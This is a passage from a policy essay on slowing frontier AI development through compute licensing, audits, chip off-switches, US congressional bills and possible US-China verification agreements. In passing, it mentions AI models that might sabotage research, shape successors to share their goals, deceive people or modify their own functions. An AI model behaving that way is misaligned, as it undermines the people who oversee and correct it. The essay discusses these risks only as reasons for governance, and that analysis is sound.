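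| Who pays most | Frontier developers, and small ones if the threshold is low | Cloud companies, foreign buyers, small users and researchers | Chip makers, then everyone who buys or rents chips | The developer and its customers |

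## Which combinations could one country adopt alone?

The United States is best placed to act alone, because most leading AI developers have their headquarters there and its export rules cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Britain or Malaysia could license data centres on its own territory, but a developer that disliked the terms could train in another country.

Even in the United States, none of the three measures would work well alone. A cluster licence does little to limit research inside the cluster, and customer checks don't cover chips that a developer owns. Off-switches could stop a company that refused to cooperate, but existing chips don't have them.

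### A package in stages

Suppose Congress passed a law in January 2027 that combined licences, customer checks, audits and off-switches. The dates below are rough estimates based on how much of each measure already exists.

Licences and customer checks could start within three to six months. Operators of clusters with 8,000 or more H100s would register them and get provisional licences, so existing clusters could keep running while officials reviewed the applications. That threshold would cover any 10²⁶ FLOP run completed within a year. Cloud providers already have much of the billing data needed for customer checks, and would report it to one government office.

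Audited accounts of compute use would take about a year to set up, because companies would have to log their jobs in a common format and auditors would have to learn to classify those jobs. Officials could limit capabilities research once they knew from the first few reports how large the errors were.

Off-switches would come much later. If chip companies need 18 months to four years to develop them, as in the estimate Ansari cites, the first chips with off-switches would arrive between mid-2028 and early 2031. Another four years might pass before enough chips had them, but the change could be faster at a leading developer. If new chips quadrupled a developer's compute in a year, three-quarters of its compute would be in chips less than a year old.

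| Part | Possible start | Evasion it closes | Evasion that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster licence | 3 to 6 months | Large clusters and training runs without approval | Work split among rented sites, and research inside a licensed cluster |
| Customer checks with pooled records | 3 to 6 months | Split jobs, and many false names | Small privately owned clusters, and foreign providers |
| Audited compute use | About a year | Moving chips from customers to research | Small experiments, and research under a false label |
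| Chip off-switch | 2028 to 2031 for the first chips | Stolen or smuggled chips, and owners who defy an order | Older chips and foreign chips |

A company with 100,000 H100s might try to train a model without approval. If it used its own cluster, inspectors could find the run in the logs. If it rented 2,500 chips from each of four providers, the government office would see the combined total. If it claimed the run was work for customers, an auditor could ask who the customers were and what they had paid. The company might also move the work to a foreign subsidiary, so the licence would have to cover its compute worldwide.

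The company could still hide some work in the audit's margin of error. Larsen and Dean's estimate suggests a margin of about six percentage points, or 6,000 of the company's 100,000 H100s. Those chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in seven weeks but would need 16 months for 10²⁶. At a company with a million H100s, the same margin would be 60,000 chips, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in seven weeks. A single run of that size would be hard to pass off as thousands of unrelated jobs, but small experiments would be easy to hide. The largest companies would therefore need more accurate audits than smaller ones.

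Better algorithms would be the biggest remaining gap. They would weaken the licence threshold every year, and only the limit on research compute would slow them much. That limit would also start late, and a company that expected it in a year would have good reason to do as much research as possible first.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

A temporary pause could cover that first year. It is the simplest of four domestic pacing options that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The group thinks the US government could require pacing immediately with very little preparation, though more preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. The group would generally start with the simplest option and work towards the hardest, but would choose either minimum compute shares or a limit on the models used for research, not both.

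The pause would stop companies from improving frontier models, including those they use internally. If companies had to use all their compute to serve outside customers, any research job would break the rule, so auditors would not have to decide what the research was for. But this rule, applied literally, would also stop safety research on those chips, which is a good reason to keep the pause short. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government is ready for rules that let training resume.

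Minimum compute shares would let some research continue. After the required 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, a company would have 5% of its compute left for everything else. The government would measure how fast models were improving, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It would keep some of the tests private so that companies couldn't train for them. A fixed share of compute doesn't account for better algorithms, so officials could raise the minimums if capabilities still grew too fast.

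The limit on models used for AI research, which involves a wait of perhaps nine months, would slow the research. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage the work or shape its successor to share its goals.

The most ambitious option is a limit on risk, enforced by independent assessors. A company would have reason to choose a safer algorithm even if it was ten times less efficient, and could move faster when it had strong evidence of safety. The AI Futures Project considers this the best system in principle, but the hardest to run well. Because risk estimates are subjective, it also offers less protection against incompetent or malicious officials.

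The group's example is a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month. Over a year, a company that used its full allowance would run a risk of about 11%, and five such companies would together run a risk of about 45% if their risks were independent. The 1% figure is only an illustration, but it shows that a real limit would have to cover the whole industry and be far lower, so assessors would have to measure very small probabilities. By December the group was arguing that pacing should not rely on companies' safety cases for now.

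The think tank IFP has proposed that the government specify which kinds of automated AI research could be dangerous and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move resources to other work, such as serving customers and building new applications. This would avoid most of the drawbacks of a slowdown if the danger never appeared, but it would depend on someone noticing in time that a company had crossed a threshold.

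### Amodei's principles and the waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law. Companies would assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development as a whole.

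Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies use models to filter data and make chips do arithmetic more efficiently, as they have for years. At the other end, a future model might build its successor without human involvement or understanding. His speed limit would separate the two with a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

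Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. It also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors seem not to have expected either measure to cost much.

Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The second delay is probably longer because each new model could be used to develop the next only after the wait. Anthropic's 14-day wait, starting on the same date, would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's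 other research would continue. These estimates are medians from the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, and the ranges around them are wide.

The estimates for waiting periods also assume that every small improvement to a model would have to wait, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version would cover only "significantly greater" capabilities. If that meant a gain of five points on a capability index, a company could add two points at a time and never have to wait, unless officials compared each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period.

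A waiting period before a new model starts work would fit well into the package. If the job logs recorded which AI agent started each experiment, auditors could check whether a new model had begun too early. The rule could also take effect before auditors were able to measure the company's total compute use.

Amodei would let the government block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. He would slow frontier AI development by blocking models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. Lifland prefers caps on research compute because he thinks risk assessment is too immature to settle arguments about individual models. But he supports letting the government block models, since the alternative is trusting companies to judge their own risks.

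Anthropic's earlier lobbying was less demanding than Amodei's November essay. In October, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that a leaked draft law from the company was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. In the November essay, Amodei wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Anthropic's next draft for lawmakers should show whether the company will lobby for this.

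### The proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress as of early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much stricter bill.

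| Bill | Main levers | Status in early December 2026 | Backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards, limits on the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| MONITOR Act | A licence for each advanced model before release | Introduced on 3 December | Adam Schiff (Democrat) |
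| FRONTIER Act | Tests and power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised in November | Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until a new department has written rules | Unveiled on 23 September | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat), some AI company employees |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the package because it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, directly limit how fast a company's capabilities grow. The center could also restrict the inputs to the company's frontier models, presumably including research compute. The government would also test models before companies used them internally, a stage that release controls miss.

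Timing is its main weakness. Hashim and colleagues note that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If effective training compute kept growing 27-fold a year, it would grow about 140-fold in that time. The government could therefore respond to an incident long before it had most of the tools to prevent one. Congress could shorten the gap by making cluster registration and a waiting period take effect within months.

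The MONITOR Act, announced by Schiff (Targeted News Service), would largely turn the Trump administration's informal approval of model releases into law. Published rules would be better than the secret ones of 2026, but approval before release would not by itself stop a company from using an unreleased model for research.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the November version would let states go further and added recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the July bill, has not formally joined the new one.

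Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This definition is so broad that a company might not know whether its existing models were legal. That would be a serious problem because individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also ban systems with warning signs of superintelligence, such as an ability to deceive people or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

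The pause in this bill would last until the new department was running and had written its rules. That could easily take more than a year, but Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with a paused United States in about six months. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, “slow it down”’* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

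Two narrower bills could support a larger package. One would have the federal testing body track how well AI systems can develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. The other would help companies share information about foreign distillation (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would add emergency shutdown.

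None of these bills is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills not passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but they would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to enact a bill.

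California may move first. SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December, combines limits on research compute with minimum spending on safety and a delay before new models can do AI research. It could also lead to limits on capabilities. Of all the proposals, the bill is the closest to the audit stage of the package. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses it but says he would not have supported a similar bill a year earlier for fear of poor implementation. But a state can't control chip exports, and companies might move their research elsewhere.

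### Would acting alone hand the lead to China?

The main argument against a domestic slowdown is that it could erase the United States' small lead over China, which Epoch AI put at seven months on average. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

How long the lead would last depends on whether Chinese companies slowed down too. Suppose both countries had been progressing at the same speed and American companies then slowed to half of it, with a seven-month lead:

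| Chinese speed compared with before | Time until China catches up | Delay to the American frontier by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 months | 7 months |
| 75% | 28 months | 14 months |
| 50% | It does not catch up | Grows for as long as the slowdown lasts |

China would probably slow somewhat, because weaker American models would give its companies less to copy, as the AI Futures Project argues. But a Brookings analysis describes how Chinese developers have responded to their chip shortage with their own engineering, such as relying heavily on designs that use only part of a model for each piece of text. They would keep making such improvements without American help, so the last row of the table is unlikely. The middle row is plausible, but nobody knows how much Chinese progress comes from copying.

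A slowdown could also make copying easier in some ways. If American companies shifted most of their compute to serving customers, prices would probably fall and distillers could send more queries. The best model would also stay the best for longer, so thieves would have more time to steal it. A package that shifted compute this way should therefore include checks on large users and require companies to protect their models' weights.

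The United States could also try to lengthen its lead before slowing down. Anthropic has argued that closing the loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If the United States then moved at half speed while China moved at full speed, that lead would last two to four years, and the American frontier would be delayed by 12 to 24 months. The estimate is a forecast by a company that would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, so the real lead could be shorter. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, supports three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, including the Chip Security Act, and thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

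A lead in models also may not decide the competition. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of staying one or two years behind in models while putting AI into robots, drones and weapons faster than the United States. If that is China's plan, a few months' difference in models matters less than the objection assumes. But the United States would need to use its own models more widely, because a smaller lead would make up less for falling behind in applications.

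A longer lead might give safety research the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but not the many years that Lifland thinks it needs. Lifland would therefore have the United States pause and negotiate with China first. If the talks failed, he would have it resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead, while trying to slow China down.

Acting alone makes the most sense for measures the United States would want anyway, such as cluster registration, customer checks and better security. A limit on research is riskier, but the government could start with a mild one and loosen it if China began to catch up.

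### President Trump's position

*The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in mid-September because he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. At the United Nations the following week, he again opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

His tone then softened somewhat. In October the White House introduced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump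 warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

The administration has been more willing to intervene than these statements suggest. It has restricted access to models and rented chips, and its new force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Trump might therefore accept the customer checks and some of the auditing in the package, especially if supporters presented them as protection against China. He would find a cap on research much harder to accept, because it would deliberately slow American companies. If a later president or Congress wanted a cap, the auditors might already know the companies well enough to help enforce it.

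## Which combinations would an agreement between the United States and China need?

An agreement would answer the main objection to a domestic slowdown, that China would use the time to catch up. It would also change which measures matter most, because a measure is useful under an agreement only if the other country can check compliance. An American authority can subpoena a company's records and take it to court, but China can't do either in the United States. A Chinese licence would give the United States no evidence of what the licensed cluster was doing.

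An agreement between the United States and China would favour limits on things foreign inspectors can count, above all chips and large clusters. Customer checks become less important, because each country would have to trust the other's cloud companies to police their own clients. Chip off-switches become much harder to accept. China summoned Nvidia over a suspected backdoor in one of the company's chips, so it is unlikely to fill its data centres with chips that Washington can turn off. Congress would hardly accept chips that Beijing can turn off. Both countries might accept a switch that neither could use alone.

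### Three plans compared

The most detailed treaty text is the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The United States and China would initially be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Nobody can recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but governments could try to stop large improvements to them.

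Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. This is a form of cluster licensing in which either country's inspectors could block a run.

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let AI development continue at a controlled speed. The project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The two governments would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's material, the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both could audit. They would then set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at roughly the level of the best human experts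 and use AI systems at that level to work on safety.

The Compute Pause Button, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, is a framework for a temporary global halt, not a treaty text, and relies more on hardware. A chip might stop after a fixed number of operations, require a new licence to continue, or be blocked from working with chips outside its group. A panel of experts would revise the compute threshold, lowering it if models began to reach the same test scores with less compute.

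| | MIRI draft agreement | Plan A | Compute Pause Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval needed above 10²² | A shared ceiling on capabilities that rises over time | For example, 10²⁵ FLOP per run or 10²⁰ operations per second per cluster |
| Chip tracking | A register of all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days | 98.5% of existing chips located, joint control of new ones | A global registry that follows chips from factory to user |
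| Inspection | Continuous checks at declared sites, and up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country | Auditors from each country in the other's data centres | Audits of supply chains and computing logs |
| Enforcement | Sanctions, with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort | Each country able to destroy the other's compute | Chips that halt at a limit, seizures and fines |
| Exit | 12 months' notice, and removal or destruction of all large clusters | Both countries could lose their compute if the deal collapsed | No treaty terms, as the pause is meant to be temporary |

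The MIRI limit is far too low for pacing. DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the limit would have prohibited a model that a Chinese company had released before MIRI wrote the draft. MIRI deliberately set the limit low to allow for better algorithms. Governments that wanted a slowdown without a halt could keep the draft's inspections and raise its limits.

The draft's challenge inspections, which are meant for suspected secret sites, also have a weakness. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, but the Council decides by consensus, so either China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory. The procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

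A veto would leave the accusing country with poor choices. The draft lets it impose sanctions or, given "credible evidence", sabotage or bomb the site as a last resort. Inspections that go ahead by default would be much safer, because a government could learn that its suspicion was mistaken before it considered an attack.

### What inspectors could do now

Inspections could begin without new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a simple method in which inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes also letting inspectors question employees and examine companies' digital records.

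Scher and colleagues would have inspectors visit the largest clusters first. They would go to sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day ten and those above 100 by day 100. Reaching the smallest covered clusters could take two years. This order makes sense because large data centres hold most of the chips. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Plan A, about 99% of AI compute is in large sites that countries could declare. Inspections on the first day would still require months of preparation, including training inspectors and agreeing on a list of sites.

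After the first count, each country would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had seen them destroyed, since otherwise a company could report working chips as scrap.

Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing. They could limit the connections between chips, which would allow inference but make large training runs impractical. They could also compare the chip-hours in a site's job records with the hours its chips could have worked. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If its records, including idle time, accounted for only 2.3 million, the missing hours would be enough for about 1.4×10²³ FLOP. A week of such gaps would be enough for a training run at the MIRI limit.

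Records can be false, so inspectors would rerun some of the jobs. Rerunning them with a company's real model and data could expose its secrets to a foreign government. The MIRI draft would let inspectors review code and data at the site but prohibit them from taking any away. If they couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

Military and intelligence data centres are a harder case. The draft would allow less intrusive checks there, with fewer foreign visits and more automated monitoring, and acknowledges that other countries might see this as unfair. The lighter checks would also give a government that wanted to cheat an obvious place to do so.

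In the Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) finds that some AI agreements could feasibly be verified but is pessimistic about verifying detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. Inspectors can count chips in a building much more easily than they can check the software in thousands of drones. An agreement to slow frontier development could leave weapons to separate talks, as long as nobody used military data centres to train frontier models.

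### What would need new technology

According to Ansari, the technologies that would help a treaty most are the least developed. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and matched them to domestic regulation, bilateral agreements, multilateral treaties and industry self-regulation. Billing records and coarse power monitoring are ready now and are enough to start supervising cooperative companies at home. Because a treaty has to deal with governments that may cheat, Ansari looks to on-chip metering, proof of training and enforcement built into the hardware.

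On-chip metering would count a chip's operations and report a total that the chip's owner could not alter. H100s already have counters, but these are easy to tamper with, so Ansari considers them suitable mainly for domestic rules. A treaty would need something stronger, such as a separate guard processor in a sealed case.

Proof of training would let a developer show how it had made a model:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights, along with a record of the code and data used since the last save.
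2. It gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each save, so it cannot change the record later without their noticing.
3. The inspectors choose some stretches of training at random and rerun them on computers they trust.
4. If the results match, the record is probably genuine.

Suppose a training record has 1,000 stretches and the developer has falsified 50 of them. Rerunning 60 would give inspectors about a 96% chance of finding at least one false stretch, using 6% of the original compute. But the method only checks training the developer has declared. It would not reveal a second model trained elsewhere, so inspectors would still need to account for all the chips.

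On-chip controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 if work on them began in January 2027, according to the estimate Ansari uses. Plan A's supporters expect its verification equipment to take only one or two years, partly because some of it would be outside the chips, for example on the cables that connect them. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

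External equipment is also easier for rivals to trust. Each government might suspect the other's chip designers of hiding functions in a chip with billions of transistors, but engineers from both countries could build a simple monitoring box together and take random samples apart to check them.

Ansari doesn't think a treaty needs unbreakable hardware. It may be enough that tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the seals that international inspectors put on nuclear material. That works only if inspectors return to check the hardware and governments agree in advance how to respond to tampering.

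### Shared keys

Shared keys could make an off-switch acceptable to both countries. A chip's licence would be valid only if several governments had signed it. Scher and colleagues mention this as one way to make leaving the agreement harder. They also suggest giving each country switches that could permanently shut off the other's clusters, or placing important data centres in third countries.

With only two keyholders, there is no good number of signatures to require. If one is enough, each country can license its own chips and the system restrains nobody. If both must sign, either can stop the other's data centres by refusing. Adding three more states would change this:

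| Signatures needed | If Washington refuses to license Chinese chips | What Beijing would need to license forbidden work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | The chips keep working | Only its own key |
| 2 of 2 | The chips stop when their licences expire | Washington's signature |
| 3 of 5, with three other states | The chips keep working if two of the other states sign | Signatures from two of the other states |

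Under the last arrangement, neither country alone could shut down the other's chips or free its own. But three smaller states would hold the deciding votes over some of the most valuable infrastructure in both countries. The two countries might not agree on which states to trust, and each would have reason to pressure the states chosen.

A refusal could also start a wider conflict. Suppose both countries must sign, the United States refuses to renew China's licences over a suspected violation, and China retaliates. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the United States had nine times as many, and each rented for $2 an hour, a complete shutdown would cost the United States about $860 million a day in lost computing and China about $96 million. China might therefore be more willing to let a dispute continue.

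Licences that lasted 30 days would give diplomats some time before the chips stopped. The agreement could also make refusing a licence less drastic by letting unlicensed chips keep running existing models over slow connections. Training would stop, but hospitals and businesses could still use those models.

The MIRI draft lists remote deactivation among the methods its technical body could use, but leaves the decision to the Executive Council. Because the Council acts by consensus, it could not turn off American or Chinese chips unless the offending country agreed. Remote deactivation might still help against other countries, or against a company that defied its own government.

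Even a well-designed switch would not replace inspectors, because a government that wanted to break the agreement would have the chips in its own territory and could assign its best engineers to remove the locks. The two countries should therefore not delay an agreement until shared keys are ready, since they can add them later.

### Hidden chips and Chinese factories

Plan A assumes that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% of China's 2 million H100-equivalents would be 30,000. Working together at 40% of their rated speed, those chips could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about a day and a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a little over three months.

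A secret project of that size could therefore easily break the MIRI limit. Plan A treats this as less worrying because it focuses on how far such a project could get. It calculates that the project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, because it would have far less compute than the projects in the open.

Smuggling makes the 98.5% figure doubtful. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute. Plan A would trace chips outside the giant data centres partly through manufacturers' customer records, which are least reliable for chips that smugglers bought under false names. If half the smuggled chips stayed hidden, a secret project could have up to 330,000, eleven times as many as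 the 98.5% figure implies.

The Chinese government could find many of these chips if it wanted to, because Chinese companies use them. Those companies might be afraid to come forward if American prosecutors could use the register against them, so the agreement would probably need an amnesty. Scher and colleagues also propose paying owners for their chips, or letting owners keep using them remotely after the chips are moved to a monitored site.

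New chips are easier to track, but inspectors would have to visit Chinese factories as well as those that supply American companies. China's best AI chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C, performs about 60% as well as an H100, according to DeepSeek researchers cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. A million of them would equal about 600,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that Huawei would be able to make millions of chips in a year but would then run short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

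That shortage would help inspectors. Only two or three companies make most of this memory, so counting it would give a rough upper limit on how many AI chips a country could make. The check will become less useful if Chinese companies learn to produce enough of the memory themselves, at factories that foreign inspectors don't yet know about.

Taiwan is another difficulty, because its factories make most of the world's advanced chips but Beijing does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet admits international nuclear inspectors under a separate arrangement with the United States. A similar arrangement could cover its chip factories without making Taiwan a party to the agreement.

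The MIRI draft would also reverse American trade policy. It would approve sales of AI chips between members by default, as long as inspectors track the chips. Washington and Beijing would both have to consent to sales of chipmaking machines, since a country that left the agreement could keep producing chips with them for years. Access to American chips would be a strong reason for China to join, but in December 2026 Congress was preparing to ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China.

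### How long would compute remain trackable?

Better algorithms would gradually make any agreement based on counting chips less reliable. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could find clusters of 10,000 H100s fairly easily but might struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10,000 H100s today. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, 100 would be enough in about four years, or in just over two and a half years at the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated.

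Both periods are shorter than the five and a half to eight years that on-chip controls might take to become widespread. An agreement that limited chips without also slowing research on algorithms could therefore fail before its best verification technology arrived. The MIRI draft would restrict both that research and work on more efficient AI chips.

Plan A would instead make companies publish their research, and people argued about this when the AI Futures Project announced the plan. One reader objected that researchers might discover and publish a method for training superhuman AI on modest hardware, and proposed limiting such knowledge to people with security clearances. Another participant pointed out that, because Chinese and American officials would sit in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any such discovery and either could use it in secret. Secrecy would keep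 the method from criminals and smaller countries, but not from the two governments most able to exploit it.

Defenders of Plan A replied that it includes serious efforts to slow algorithmic progress and relies mainly on adding chips to make models more capable. A contributor to the project preferred a version with strict limits on the supply of chips, and thought these limits alone could provide 15 to 30 years of extra time in many scenarios. That version would leave fewer chips to hide and would slow algorithmic research. But it would give both countries less of the economic growth that is supposed to make Plan A attractive.

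### The case against Plan A

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A explains how the two countries would watch and threaten each other but not how they would make decisions. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release. Chinese regulators think this is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban.

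The essay replies that treaties are supposed to replace this kind of contest with agreed procedures. Without treaties, a disagreement about research could escalate to "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can destroy the other's compute but would lose its own. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air. The warning signs for AI would be the opinions of experts who often disagree, so a government might misread them or use them as an excuse. China might even choose to destroy both countries' compute if its economy depended less on AI than the American economy did.

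Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project answered that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He thinks transparency and deterrence would still be a big improvement on the present race, even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came. That is a fair defence of Plan A as a goal, but the criticism is still strong because a government would want to know the rules before deciding whether to make its economy vulnerable to a rival. An agreement could set deadlines for answering complaints, as the MIRI draft does, and freeze the disputed research while the two sides negotiate.

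The essay also expresses doubt that China would feel a need for such an intrusive deal. Plan A argues that China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The essay puts the American lead in models at only about eight months and notes that China is ahead in robots, batteries, electricity and many other industries. Kokotajlo conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but thought the United States would then have more.

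For now, spending figures support Plan A's view. In congressional testimony in April 2026, Chan said that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion that year alone. These figures don't show whether Chinese leaders regard the gap as dangerous.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog suggested that China might sign an agreement to slow the United States down while continuing a secret project, and that it would gain from the delay even if the project achieved little. This is a problem for any plan in which the leading country gives up more than the one behind it. The United States could reduce its risk by slowing down in steps, taking each step only after successful inspections in China.

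The essay's last major objection concerns privacy. Governments would be physically able to read what passes through monitored data centres, which by the 2030s might include most business and political work. Plan A promises that some consumer services will keep no data, but it caps fully private services at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with far more private computing and without its ban on open-weight models, and that surveillance would probably be worse under the alternatives. The essay's author noted that the plan has elaborate measures to stop countries from leaving but none to make them respect the privacy rules.

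Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A assumes one alarmed American president could carry out the whole programme. Private companies own the data centres and could challenge the programme in court, and Congress controls the money. Friedman reports that Plan A's authors give it a 3% to 15% chance, and see about a 48% chance that it would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

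*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* ranks the collapse of an agreement as a bigger danger than secret projects. Alexander cites the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years, and the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which survived for decades before the last one expired in 2026. A collapse would be especially dangerous under Plan A because both countries would have spent years building more chips. The MIRI draft avoids some of that danger by letting its Council cap chip production and by requiring a country that leaves to give up its large clusters. But a government determined to leave might refuse, as North Korea did when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme.

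### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Neither government's public position was close to any of these plans. China had dismissed the American pacing proposal. The Center for American Progress urged the two countries to use their September meeting to start creating more time for AI safety, but Trump spoke against global control of AI at the United Nations that month. He was later open to guardrails, but only if the United States stayed ahead of China, whereas Plan A offers China a tie.

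The United States and China have more common ground on testing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that both countries would benefit from sharing advances in safety tests. It adds that China already requires registration and testing of AI models, and that this has not dramatically slowed innovation. Chinese officials therefore have practice in supervising AI companies, although foreign inspectors could not locate chips from a register of models.

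Scher and colleagues suggest starting with measures that require much less trust. The two governments could open a hotline for AI emergencies and promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals. They could then exchange confidential lists of their largest data centres and give notice before very large training runs. Each could compare the other's list with satellite images and its own intelligence before accepting any limit.

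If the lists proved accurate, the two countries could try a few inspections at commercial sites and then agree to a shared limit on training and research compute. The United States could build its half of the system under a domestic licensing law and offer China access to it in return for the same access to China's half. Shared keys would have to wait for new chips, but inspectors could begin enforcing a limit years earlier. Other countries would have to join before long. Scher and colleagues expect that if a halt bound only the United States and China, developers elsewhere could reach today's frontier within a couple of years.
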